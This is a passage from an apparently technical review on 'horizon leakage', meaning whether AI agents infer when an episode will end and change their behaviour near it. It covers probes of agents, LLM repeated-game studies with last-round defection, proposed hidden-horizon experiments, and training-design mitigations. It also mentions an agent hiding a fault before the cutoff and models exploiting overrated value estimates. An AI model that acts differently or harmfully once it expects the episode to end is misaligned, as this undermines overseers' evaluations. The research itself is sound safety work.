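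Ustaomeroglu and colleagues obtained clearer results by compressing the activations into a small set of codes and estimating the mutual information between them. In the grammar task, the information about later processing fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a task of finding a path through a network, the information stayed high, and was sometimes higher for a later stop on the path than for the first. How far ahead activations carry information therefore seems to depend on the task, and a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

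A failure to predict later words also doesn't rule out an estimate of length, because a model could represent that about 200 tokens remain without representing which ones. The path-finding experiments can't test this because every correct path in a given version had the same number of stops, so the remaining length followed from the number of stops already written.

### Probes of agents that take many steps

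Work on multi-step agents has paid more attention to whether they will succeed than to how many steps remain. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, studied a Llama-2-7B agent in ScienceWorld and in AlfWorld, a simulated household. They judged each step by letting the agent continue from it several times and recording how well the continuations turned out. Linear probes on the agent's activations could distinguish promising steps from failing ones. In preliminary tests, steering the agent toward success also improved its results.

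When an episode ends either at task completion or at a step limit, success and remaining length are related. Suppose the limit is 40 steps and successful runs usually finish by step 20. At step 15, a prediction of success implies about five more steps, and a prediction of failure implies 25. A researcher who knows the limit can therefore use a success probe as a rough length probe, even if the agent has no information about the limit.

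An observer may be able to predict whether an agent will succeed without reading its activations. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) converted agents' actions and the environment's responses into numerical summaries, without using the agents' activations or written reasoning. Across three benchmarks and three models, their best predictors ranked a successful run above a failed run of the same task up to 95 percent of the time. A probe of an agent's activations should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses the same visible record.

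Length forecasts also exist for agents, such as *TokenCast* (2026), which forecasts token consumption during a run. Such a forecast can test for horizon leakage only if the run ends at a hidden limit that varies independently of the task.

In a reinforcement-learning agent, an estimate of the remaining steps may already be among the outputs. Many of these agents estimate their future return, or value. If each step earns 1 point and only the time limit can end the episode, the value with r steps left is

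V = (1 − γ^r)/(1 − γ)

A researcher can solve this for r:

r = ln(1 − (1 − γ)V) / ln γ

With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 39.5 corresponds to 50 remaining steps. This conversion would work for the time-aware pendulum agent of Pardo and colleagues, but that agent received the remaining time as an input. The recurrent agents of Deverett and colleagues kept a readable count without that input, though they were timing an interval within a trial, not the time left before a hidden limit.

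When the episode limit is hidden, researchers could compare an agent's value estimates for the same observation early and late in the episode. A lower estimate later on would suggest that the agent distinguishes the two situations. But the agent could be responding to elapsed steps rather than remaining steps, so the comparison would also need episodes of different lengths.

### An experiment with a hidden horizon

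A direct test needs episodes with the same number of elapsed steps but different hidden lengths. Suppose a language-model agent sorts customer messages from an endless queue, one per step, so only a step limit ends the episode. The harness sets this limit at 60 or 120 steps with equal probability and doesn't show it to the agent. At step 40, either 20 or 80 steps remain.

The researcher trains a probe on activations from steps before 60 and tests it on new episodes. At these steps, the step count and the stopping rule leave the two limits, 60 and 120, equally likely. At step 40, either 20 or 80 steps remain, so any prediction in that range based only on the count and the rule is off by 30 steps on average. The researcher should leave out steps after 60, because an agent that knew the rule could then infer that the limit was 120.

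If the harness hides the limit perfectly, no probe should do better than chance, because nothing in the agent's observations depends on the limit. A probe that consistently beat chance in this condition would suggest an unnoticed cue or a mistake in the experiment, such as using steps from the same episode for both training and testing.

The researcher can then add a cue of known strength. Suppose the word "quick" appears in the instructions of three quarters of the short episodes and one quarter of the long ones, and the agent has learned this pattern from earlier episodes. A perfect reasoner would identify the limit 75 percent of the time. A probe that also reached 75 percent would not show that the agent had inferred the limit, because the probe could just be detecting the word "quick".

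The researcher could address this problem by training the probe on episodes in which the instructions state the limit, then testing it on episodes in which only the word "quick" hints at it. If the probe still separated short episodes from long ones, the agent's activations would represent the two cues similarly, as expected if both fed into an estimate of the remaining steps. This test matters because transfer from counting tasks to other text was poor.

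Several baselines would help to rule out simpler explanations:

| Baseline | What it uses | What the probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Count and rule | Elapsed steps and the stopping rule | The activations carry information beyond the step count |
| Visible record | A simple predictor applied to the agent's text | The model has made the information easier to extract |
| Untrained model | Activations of the same architecture with random weights | The signal depends on what the model has learned |
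| Shuffled lengths | The same activations with the wrong labels | The probe isn't fitting chance patterns |

Predicting the remaining length more accurately from activations than from the visible record doesn't mean that the activations add information about the limit, because within an episode they depend only on the agent's text and its fixed weights.

The next test uses a stopping rule that was not used to train the probe. If the limits are 90 and 150 steps, a probe that only sorts episodes into two groups would give predictions suited to the familiar limits of 60 and 120. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being the last and there are no cues, the correct prediction is always 99 further steps. A probe whose prediction fell steadily in this case would probably be tracking elapsed steps.

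A probe that predicts the wrong remaining length could also be correctly reading the agent's mistaken belief about when the episode will end. To check, the researcher could tell the agent that the limit is 60 steps when it is 120. At step 40, a probe that reads the agent's belief should predict 20 remaining steps, although 80 remain.

Finally, the researcher has to test whether the agent uses the information. This requires an action that is worthwhile only near the end, like the jump in the Last Moment problem. For example, the agent might be able to mark all waiting messages as answered, which earns points immediately but leads to penalties for complaints at every later step. The researcher would first confirm that the agent saves this action for the end in episodes with a stated limit.

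If the agent relies on the probed direction, steering toward "few steps left" should make it take the action early, and steering the other way should keep it from taking the action at the last step. Ablating the direction should make the action's timing depend less on the limit. Random directions of the same size should not have these effects, and the agent should still sort ordinary messages correctly. If either check fails, the intervention may only have disrupted the model.

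The researcher should also train a probe for elapsed steps and repeat the intervention after removing the part of the direction that the two probes share. If the effect disappears, the agent may have been following its step count. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may also represent the same information along other directions.

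## Whether agents act on the horizon they infer

An agent that has information about when an episode will end won't necessarily use it. Suppose a language model is playing a ten-round game and its prompt lists the results of nine rounds. The prompt gives the model enough information to work out that the current round is the last. The model may reason about this, for example by writing that its opponent can no longer retaliate, but it may not, and even if it does, it may not change its move.

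A model's information about the horizon, its reasoning and its behavior may not match. For example, a model can write that the last round has come and still cooperate, or it can defect in round ten out of a habit learned in other ten-round games, without reasoning about the end. Researchers therefore need different evidence for each: probes or direct questions for information, the text a model writes before choosing for reasoning, and a comparison of choices under different horizons for behavior.

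### Why researchers use repeated games

In most tasks it is hard to say how a sensible agent should behave differently near the end. The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a precise answer, and each round yields one simple choice to record. Let c be a player's payoff for mutual cooperation, d the payoff for mutual defection, and b the payoff for betraying a cooperating partner. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. Against Grim, which answers any defection by defecting forever, constant cooperation earns c/(1 − δ) on average, and constant defection earns b + δd/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

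δ ≥ (b − c)/(b − d)

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used payoffs of 3, 1 and 5, with 0 for a betrayed player. Cooperation then pays if the game continues with a probability of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Their three chances of ending fall on both sides of that threshold:

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
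|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because cooperating with a partner who always defects loses points. If self-interested players know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, proves this for a game in which agents can pay to help one another and see a public record of past behavior.

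### Reasons that mention the horizon

Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in tournaments against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The prompt gave the payoffs, the chance of ending and the past moves, and asked for a written reason before each choice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played under all three chances of ending. (The counts of reasons at 10 and 25 percent appear to include older models from the same companies.)

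| Chance of ending | Gemini: reasons that mention the horizon | Gemini: cooperation | OpenAI: reasons that mention the horizon | OpenAI: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 696 of 1,077 | 85.2% | 380 of 652 | 87.6% |
| 25% | 120 of 218 | 76.8% | 55 of 129 | 87.1% |
| 75% | 146 of 148 | 2.2% | 3 of 10 | 95.7% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating in the one condition where cooperation isn't advantageous, and nearly all the reasons it gave there referred to the horizon. OpenAI's model cooperated most in that condition. In one of its reasons, it wrote that the game had a 75 percent chance of ending, but it cooperated anyway, with the stated aim of building trust. Its sample is only ten because low-scoring players lost their places in later phases, and it soon dropped out.

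It is harder to establish whether the written reasons caused the choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasons show how the models decided. Their most persuasive example is the only sampled case where Gemini mentioned the horizon and cooperated when the game had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. Gemini had calculated an expected length of four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. A game that lasts four rounds on average has a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, and cooperation is worthwhile in such a game, so Gemini's choice was consistent with its error.

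That is a single case, and in general the stated chance of ending could cause both the remark and the move. In the games with a 25 percent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 62.5 percent of the time when the reason it gave mentioned the horizon and 81.6 percent when it didn't. For OpenAI's model, the figures were 81.8 and 78.4 percent. Earlier moves in the game may explain these differences, since a model may be more likely to think about the end when its opponent has just defected. A stronger test would edit the number of rounds given in the model's written reasoning before it chooses, then check whether its move changes.

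The counts are also uncertain. Two language models classified a sample of about 3,200 reasons, and in 84 percent of cases they agreed on whether and how a reason mentioned the horizon. In one summary of the results, 95 percent of Gemini's reasons and 76 percent of OpenAI's mention the horizon overall, but the counts by condition add up to only 70 and 58 percent. The cooperation rates don't depend on this classification, so they are more reliable.

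### Fixed and random endings

A model can also respond to whether a game's length is fixed or random without tracking how much of the game is left. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six language models the rules of Dal Bó's 2005 experiment with human players. The payoffs were 65 for mutual cooperation, 35 for mutual defection, 100 for betraying and 10 for being betrayed, so cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 35/65, or about 0.54. The prompt gave either a fixed length of one, two or four rounds or a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same lengths on average.

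| Average length | People, fixed end | People, random end | Models, fixed end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 rounds | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 rounds | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

A game that continues with probability 0 is a one-round game, so the two descriptions in the top row are equivalent. People treated them almost alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt described a random ending. Raising the continuation probability from 0 to 0.75 then added less than 5 percentage points to the models' cooperation rate. On average, therefore, the models responded mostly to the description of a random ending and hardly at all to the probability.

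Almost all of the average gap in the one-round game comes from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rose from 37.5 to 100 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 25 to 62.5 percent, while the other four models averaged about 9 percent under both descriptions. Each figure is based on only 32 choices per model.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, cooperated at most 9 percent of the time in any condition. Theory predicts defection in a one-round game, but these models also defected when the continuation probability was 0.75, where it allows mutual cooperation. Their defection therefore doesn't show that they took the horizon into account. Reasoning before answering doesn't always lead to defection, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used extended reasoning and cooperated between 25 and 66 percent of the time.

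Models responded similarly to the kind of ending in a game with more players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in groups of four. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays each of the four players 0.4 tokens, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. One version of the prompt gave the length as ten rounds, and another gave an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round.

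The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more under the random ending. The condition for cooperation predicts this increase. A player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, 44 as the only free rider, and 20 if nobody contributes, so full contribution requires a continuation probability of at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), or one half. A longer game doesn't explain the difference, since the random version lasts five rounds on average. The smaller models contributed about the same under both endings, as did versions of any size that weren't trained to follow instructions.

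### The last round

To test whether the models also respond to their position in the game, Teo added a sentence announcing the final round. A self-interested player should contribute nothing at that point, and people usually contribute less than before. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount at every temperature (a setting for the randomness of its output) except one, and Teo treats that exception as noise. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and doesn't reason backward from the end.

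The prompt may be part of the reason, since its instruction to respond only with an amount left little room for written reasoning. The paper's example of the final-round prompt also lists only two completed rounds of a ten-round game. If the test used that history, the final-round announcement contradicted the rest of the prompt.

Some newer models do change their behavior in the last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the prompt gave the total number of rounds. Across ten cooperation games, including several prisoner's dilemmas, Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9 percent cooperation, stayed above 54 percent through round nine and fell to zero in round ten, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. The opponents followed fixed strategies, so a sudden change in their behavior probably doesn't explain the drop. The Gemini 3 models' written reasons changed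 at the same point, from trust and reputation to defection. This is the clearest case in which models were told the horizon, reasoned about it and acted on it, although each of the newest models played only once against each strategy in each game.

Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 56 to 59 percent of the time in the last round. The Gemini models did collapse into defection at the end, but these three did not, although Teo cites the study as evidence that frontier models do. The two Opus models cooperated nearly 100 percent of the time in round one, but their later decline is not necessarily an endgame effect, because some of the opponents defected from the start and Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated with an opponent that had just defected.

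Cooperation in the last round doesn't show that a model overlooked the end. The Claude models cited fairness and mutual benefit, so they may have recognized the last round and cooperated anyway. They may also not have applied backward induction at all, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Constant defection is equally uninformative. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round, so its cooperation could hardly fall further at the end.

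The change can also start before the last round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents choose how much to produce, and their joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and in the final round an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5. The paper interprets this as altruism that fades continuously as the remaining horizon shrinks. Two late moves are weak evidence of a continuous decline, because a simple plan to start defecting just before the end could produce the same moves.

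### Stated horizons and inferred ones

Nearly all of these studies tell models either the horizon or that it is unknown, so they measure how models respond to a stated horizon, whereas horizon leakage requires a model to infer one. Gemini 3 Pro only had to compare the current round number with ten. Its behavior shows that it would probably exploit a known end, but not that it could detect a hidden one. A model that ignores an announced last round might still be able to infer a hidden one and not act on it.

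Telling agents that the length is unknown draws their attention to the end, so it isn't a neutral way to hide the length. In Chupilkin's three-player games, for example, Claude Sonnet guessed that period ten was a natural point to defect.

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) came closer to the comparison that matters by stating the number of rounds in some prompts and withholding it in others. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large played ten-round games in five languages. Players received penalties instead of rewards. Each received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received 10. In two variants, the researchers changed the penalties to make cooperation more or less attractive.

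The published results don't establish the effect of withholding the length. According to one passage, penalties were lower, and cooperation therefore higher, when the number of rounds was unknown, especially for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English. According to another, penalties were higher in every setting when the number was unknown, and the same two models are named as doing better when they knew it. The round-by-round results combine games of known and unknown length, so an endgame effect in the unknown-length games wouldn't be visible.

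A test for leakage also has to give the agent a cue from which it could infer the end. In the hidden 15-round game of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, cooperation stayed high to the end, but the round number alone gave the models no basis for expecting round 15 to be the last. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, the program stopped any match that reached 30 rounds, and the listed contents of the prompt don't include this cap. With a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, about one match in 21 would get that far. But every match began with an empty history, so a model couldn't have learned the cap from earlier matches.

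Outside games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early near what it took to be its context limit. This suggests that a believed limit can change behavior, but the model was designed to receive information about its limit.

### How much depends on the wording

The one-round game in Zheng and colleagues' study shows that wording can change cooperation even when the horizon stays the same. Teo found that smaller Qwen models contributed more when the prompt described the game as a competition than when it described teamwork, while larger ones contributed less. Buscemi and colleagues found that the language of the prompt also affected cooperation. These effects weaken some conclusions about horizons much more than others.

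They weaken the comparison of fixed and random endings most. With a continuation probability of 0, the models already cooperated 17 percentage points more than in the equivalent fixed game. The gap was also 17 points at 0.5, and it was 14 at 0.75. The wording alone could therefore account for the whole difference. Teo's finding that a random ending raises contributions has the same weakness, because it depends on one wording for each kind of ending. A prompt with the random-ending wording and a continuation probability of 0 would be a useful control. A last-round drop might also appear if the prompt encouraged written reasoning.

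Gemini's collapse in cooperation at a 75 percent chance of ending is harder to attribute to wording, because the researchers changed only the probability in the prompt. The share of reasons that mention the horizon is less reliable, because the prompt repeats the chance of ending before every move and asks for a reason, which probably elicits more such remarks than the model would otherwise write.

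Gemini 3 Pro's switch in round ten is the most robust of these results, because rounds nine and ten used the same format and the labels and order of the options were randomized. The Claude models' cooperation in the last round could still depend on how the game was described. The study's design included other cover stories and goals, but these weren't tested at scale.

### What a direct test would need

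A direct test of whether agents act on a leaked horizon needs an unannounced length, a cue that the researcher can switch on and off, and a payoff for acting late. Suppose a model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program that uses Grim, which cooperates until the model defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each game lasts 8 or 16 rounds with equal probability. The prompt doesn't mention the length, but it contains records of earlier games that let the model learn the two possible lengths.

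The cue to a game's length could be the prompt's unit for payoffs, either "points" or "tokens". In half of the sessions, "points" always means a short game and "tokens" a long one. In the other half, the researcher assigns the words at random, so they carry no information about length. The records of earlier games follow the same rule as the current game.

The important choice comes in round 8. If the cue carries no information, the game is equally likely to end there or to continue for eight more rounds. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in each further round, for an average of 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Cooperating earns 3 now and, if the game continues, the model can earn another 26 by cooperating for seven rounds and defecting in the last, for an average of 3 + 0.5 × 26 = 16. A self-interested model should therefore cooperate. It should defect if a reliable cue indicates a short game, because it then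 earns 5 instead of 3.

If the model defects in round 8 more often when "points" reliably means a short game than when the word is random, it has acted on the leak. The cue has to be very reliable for this to work. If q is the probability that the game is short, defecting is better only when

5 + 8(1 − q) > 3 + 26(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 8/9. With a cue that is right 75 percent of the time, a model could make the correct inference and still have good reason to cooperate.

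Round 16 is a check in both kinds of session, because a model that knows the possible lengths can tell from the step count alone that this round is the last. A model that cooperates there either hasn't learned those lengths or isn't inclined to betray its partner. To tell which, the researcher could give a separate copy of the model the same prompt and ask how many rounds remain. A separate copy is useful because asking the model that is playing might draw its attention to the end and change its next move.

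The researcher should first run games with an announced length. A model that cooperates in an announced last round, as the Claude models often did, would probably also cooperate in a last round it had inferred, so a test with a hidden length would miss the leak. For such a model, the researcher should use a task that rewards acting late but has no partner to betray, such as the Last Moment problem.

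## Ways to reduce leakage and what they cost

A designer can make the end of an episode unpredictable, hide the cues that predict it, or change the training reward so that the agent gains nothing by acting differently near the end. All of these have drawbacks, and in some tasks the agent does better when it is given the episode length.

### Making the end unpredictable

Under a known, constant hazard, the step count gives no information about the remaining length, but episode lengths vary a lot. At a hazard of 1% per step, episodes last 100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 99.5. If every step earns one point, returns have the same spread, and a designer needs about 400 episodes to estimate the average return with a standard error of 5 points, whereas one episode would be enough if the length were fixed at 100 steps.

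Using the same random lengths for every agent makes comparisons less noisy. Fréchette and Yuksel did this with people, reusing the random sequences from one version of their experiment in the others. But an agent trained repeatedly on the same few lengths could learn them, so the method is safer for testing than for training.

Random lengths can also waste computing time if many episodes run in parallel and all must finish before the next training update. In a batch of 64 episodes, each with a 1% chance of ending at each step, the longest lasts about 470 steps on average, so almost 80% of the capacity is idle. A training program can avoid most of this waste by starting a new episode whenever one ends.

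Any real setup also needs a cap on episode length, and an episode that reaches the cap has a recognizable last step. A cap at seven times the average length ends about one episode in 1,100, and a cap at 14 times the average ends about one in 1.3 million. Raising the cap adds little to the average compute used, but the system must be able to handle the longest episodes. If a language model adds 2,000 tokens per step to a 200,000-token context window without compaction, the window fills at about step 100 and caps the episode. Keeping the share of episodes that reach this cap below one in a thousand requires a hazard of about 6.7% per step, so the average episode lasts only 15 steps.

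When an episode ends should also not depend on the state of the task. For example, the harness can give the agent a new puzzle whenever the agent solves one, and end the episode at a random step. The agent then can't infer the end from its progress, but it gets no practice at deciding when its work is done.

### The stopping rule in Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 simulated environments that test how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. In one family of environments, agents collect objects that stand for moves in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and then play against each other. Nearly all episodes in this family last at least 1,000 steps and then have a 10 percent chance of ending after each further 100 steps.

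The hazard is therefore 10 percent at steps 1,100, 1,200 and so on, and zero at every other step. The average length is 1,000 + 100/0.1, or 2,000 steps. A designer who wanted to spread the same risk evenly over each 100-step interval would need a hazard of

1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.00105

or about 0.1 percent per step.

An agent that knows the rule and the step count can be certain the episode won't end before step 1,100. Its expected number of further steps falls from 1,999 at step 1 to 1,000 at step 1,000. After that, it repeatedly falls from 999 just after one possible ending to 900 at the next.

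The jump in the Last Moment problem would never be worthwhile under this rule, because the agent would have to expect at least 900 penalties. An action with a smaller, one-time penalty could still be worthwhile at some steps. If an action gains 1 point now and loses 1.05 points at the next step, the agent loses 0.05 points overall at most steps. But at step 1,100 there is a 10 percent chance that the penalty never comes, so the agent gains 1 − 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.055 points on average. If the risk of the episode ending were spread evenly, the action would lose points on average at every step.

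The long guaranteed period does provide plenty of data. In the two-player versions, trained agents usually interact more than 50 times per episode.

Episodes end differently in other environments in the suite. In one where agents plant and eat berries, episodes always last 2,000 steps. In a one-shot version of rock-paper-scissors, the first interaction ends the episode, so the agents control when it ends. In Coins, a game about collecting colored coins, episodes last at least 300 steps, with a chance of ending every 100 steps after that. Agapiou and colleagues give this chance as 0.05 percent, which would make the average episode about 200,000 steps long. A chance of 5 percent would give about 2,300 steps, so the printed figure is probably an error.

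### Block random termination

Fréchette and Yuksel introduced block random termination to observe longer games without changing the players' incentives. In their experiment, a match had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, but players played in blocks of four rounds. They learned only at the end of a block whether the match had already ended, and in which round. They earned nothing for any rounds after that one.

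In theory, the incentives are the same as under an ordinary random ending. A player's choice matters only if the match has lasted until that round, and if it has, the next round still has a 75 percent chance of counting.

For an artificial agent, this method separates the last scored step from the last step of the run. If the harness produces a message that reveals it is shutting down, that message marks the end of a block, and the last scored step may have come earlier.

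In the first 12 matches, mutual cooperation paid each player 40 points and mutual defection 20. A lone defector got 48 and the other player 12. The results for 50 students with the ordinary random ending and 42 with blocks were:

| | Ordinary random ending | Block random termination |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 75% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 65% | 41% |
| Estimated share of players who always defect | 14% | 25% |
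| Rounds played per match | 4.5 | 6.1 |

The difference in first-round cooperation is statistically significant, but the difference in the share who always defect isn't. The difference in cooperation over all rounds is harder to interpret because the block version includes more late rounds and cooperation declines within a match.

In six more matches, the researchers reduced the reward for mutual cooperation to 24 points, too little to sustain it in theory. First-round cooperation fell to 20 percent with the ordinary ending and 18 percent with blocks, so players responded to the incentives under both methods. Cooperation rose slightly at the start of a new block, but this effect had disappeared by the twelfth match.

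The method required about 36 percent more rounds per match, and the designer must be able to cancel the extra rounds. If an agent sends a real email in an unscored step, the recipient still gets it.

### Hiding the cues

An agent can still count its own turns after the designer removes counters and timestamps. It helps to remove them during training too, so that the agent is less likely to learn to keep time from them. Without them, the agent can't meet real deadlines or notice that its data are out of date, so this method doesn't suit tasks that depend on the time.

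Compaction and context resets remove the turns an agent could count, but it may still find the count in a summary, a notes file or the state of the task. A regular schedule of resets also creates a new cue. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps, the harness resets the context every 20 steps, and the handoff omits the number of steps taken so far. The agent can't tell which of the five segments it is in, but it can learn that episodes end only at the twentieth step of a segment. At that step, the chance that the episode is about to end is one in five, and at every other step it is zero. Varying the reset times would weaken this cue. Resets also use extra tokens and can lose details that the agent needs.

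A designer can also show the agent a larger limit than the harness enforces, as Cognition did when it enabled a million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. The agent can still estimate how much text it has used, and the method works only while the agent believes the displayed limit.

Training may remove that belief. If every training episode shows a limit of one million tokens but stops at 200,000, the model can learn that the displayed limit means 200,000, and the display then reveals as much as an accurate one would. A model could also learn about the practice from published accounts, including Cognition's own.

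If the designer sometimes misreported the limit, accurate displays would become less useful too. Suppose an agent has learned that half of all million-token displays are false and that the real limit in those cases is 200,000. As it approaches 200,000 tokens, it should expect a 50 percent chance of a cutoff, so it may wrap up early even when the display is accurate. The designer could avoid this problem by making the higher limit real, ending most episodes earlier at random, and telling the agent that episodes work this way.

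### Removing the reason to act on the end

Partial-episode bootstrapping changes what the agent learns from a cutoff, so in principle it can work even if the agent knows exactly when the cutoff will come. Suppose that a task has no natural end and that training episodes stop at step T. The full return from step t consists of the rewards before the cutoff and the discounted return after it:

G(t) = [R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1) R(T)] + γ^(T−t) G(T)

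The agent never observes G(T), because the episode has stopped. Pardo and colleagues replace it with v̂(S_T), the agent's current estimate of the future return from the state it is in at the cutoff. In a method that updates after every step, a step with reward r that leads to state s′ has the training target

y = r, if the task itself has ended

y = r + γ v̂(s′), in all other cases, including a cutoff

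A learner that treats the cutoff as a real end uses r alone.

In the Last Moment problem, the agent earns 1 point for jumping from state A to state B, then loses 1 point for each step in B. If the task continued forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, being in B would be worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If the learner treats the cutoff as a real end, the target for jumping at the last step is 1, which is better than the 0 for staying in A. If it bootstraps at the cutoff, the target is 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98, the same as at any other step, so knowing the cutoff gives the agent no reason to jump.

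This depends on the value estimate. At the start of training, when the estimate for B may still be 0, a jump at the last step appears to be worth 1. The jump stops looking attractive only once the estimate falls below about −1.

The error can be permanent if the value estimate depends on the step count. In ten-step episodes, the agent never acts after step 10, so it never observes the losses B causes from then on. If the learner stores a separate value for each state and step count, the value of B after step 10 stays at its initial 0, and nothing offsets the reward for the jump at step 10. A designer can prevent this by leaving the clock out of the value estimate, even if the agent uses it to choose actions. But a recurrent network or a language model may keep its own count. Varying the cutoff also helps, because some episodes then continue past step 10. Pardo and colleagues' experiments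 with bootstrapping don't test this problem, since those agents had no time input.

The method worked well without a time input. The Hopper agent, for example, kept hopping for a million steps after training on episodes of only a few hundred (Pardo and colleagues say 200 steps in their introduction and 300 where they describe the experiment). In another task, the agent controlled a ball that pushed a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the agent trained without it.

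If short episodes always start in the same place, the agent may never visit distant states and so can't learn their value. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend random starting states. In their three-step grid task, which has random starts, the agent with bootstrapping learned to head for the 50-point goal from every cell, even when it started too far away to reach the goal within one episode. This worked because the values it learned in one episode carried over to others.

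The method is easy to apply where the software already estimates values. *ELearningAgentsCompletion*, a page in Epic Games' documentation for its Learning Agents plugin, lists truncation as a separate setting, for which the program estimates the final return.

The value added at the cutoff also has to reflect the consequences of the agent's earlier actions. Fréchette and Yuksel tested a similar substitution with people. Players played four rounds with shrinking payoffs, then made one last choice in place of the rest of an endless game. If both chose to cooperate, each got 50.6 points, the discounted value of mutual cooperation from round five onward.

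Experienced players didn't use this last choice to reward or punish what their partner had done earlier, and cooperation declined over the first four rounds, much as it does in games with a known end. Similarly, if a coding agent hides a fault that the value estimator can't detect, bootstrapping won't discourage the agent from hiding it just before the cutoff.

Bootstrapping also doesn't help if the task itself ends the episode, because the learner then assigns zero value to anything after that point. Instead, the designer has to score what the agent leaves behind. For example, the vending-machine benchmark AutoVend counts unsold stock.

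### Language-model training without a value estimate

Many training methods for language models, including the one in the Skywork report, compare each answer's score with a group average and don't estimate values, so they have no value estimate to add when an answer is cut off. Developers usually penalize or mask truncated answers, but neither estimates what would have followed.

Masking, which leaves truncated answers out of the group entirely, amounts to assuming that they would have been correct as often as the finished ones. In the group of four correct, four wrong and eight truncated answers, half of the finished answers are correct, so this assumption gives each truncated answer an expected score of 0.5. The group average is then 0.5, and the differences from it are +0.5 for correct answers, −0.5 for wrong ones and 0 for truncated ones, the same as with masking. If most truncated answers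 are endless repetition, a penalty is more accurate.

A developer could replace this assumption with an estimate by letting a sample of truncated answers continue under a higher limit. This uses extra computation on the longest answers. Training a separate value model would use less computation per answer, but if the value model overrates some states, the language model could learn to reach the cutoff in them.

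### The case for telling agents their budget

If the time limit is part of the task, hiding it can make an agent worse at the task and harder to train. When Pardo and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, agents without time information often became much worse during training. On Hopper, one such agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for not falling.

A budget can also help a search agent decide when to stop exploring. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built such an agent to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches. The program keeps a tree of partial lines of research, and the language model scores the progress of each. The program then chooses which line to continue, with a probability proportional to

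V^(1/r)

where V is the score and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, the program chooses the better one 67 percent of the time with the full budget, 80 percent with half left and 94 percent with a quarter left.

Li and colleagues compared this agent with repeated independent attempts followed by a majority vote, using the same limits on searches and tokens. The figures are the average percentages of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions:

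| Model | Voting, 5 searches | Voting, 20 searches | Budget-aware search, 5 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.4 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 29.3 | 38.6 |

Much of this gain may come from the tree and the scores rather than the budget. In a separate comparison that isolates the budget rule, GPT-OSS-20B with 10 searches reached 26.8 percent accuracy with voting, 30.9 percent with the scored tree, and 38.8 percent when the program also used the remaining budget to choose between lines.

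These results support using the budget, but they are weaker evidence for telling the model about it. The model gets a budget hint only once, when it plans the search, and the harness does the rest of the budgeting. A designer could let the harness manage the budget while giving the model little information about when the episode will end. Zhu and colleagues' BudgetMix experiments are better evidence for disclosure, because their agents received the number of remaining turns in the prompt and learned to work under tight limits. However, training on varied limits may account for much of the gain.

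Telling the agent its remaining budget is most useful when the agent has to pace its own work and a last-minute change in behavior would do little harm. If the main concern is a harmful final action, the designer can have the harness track the budget without showing it to the agent, and include later consequences in the reward.

### How to audit a training setup

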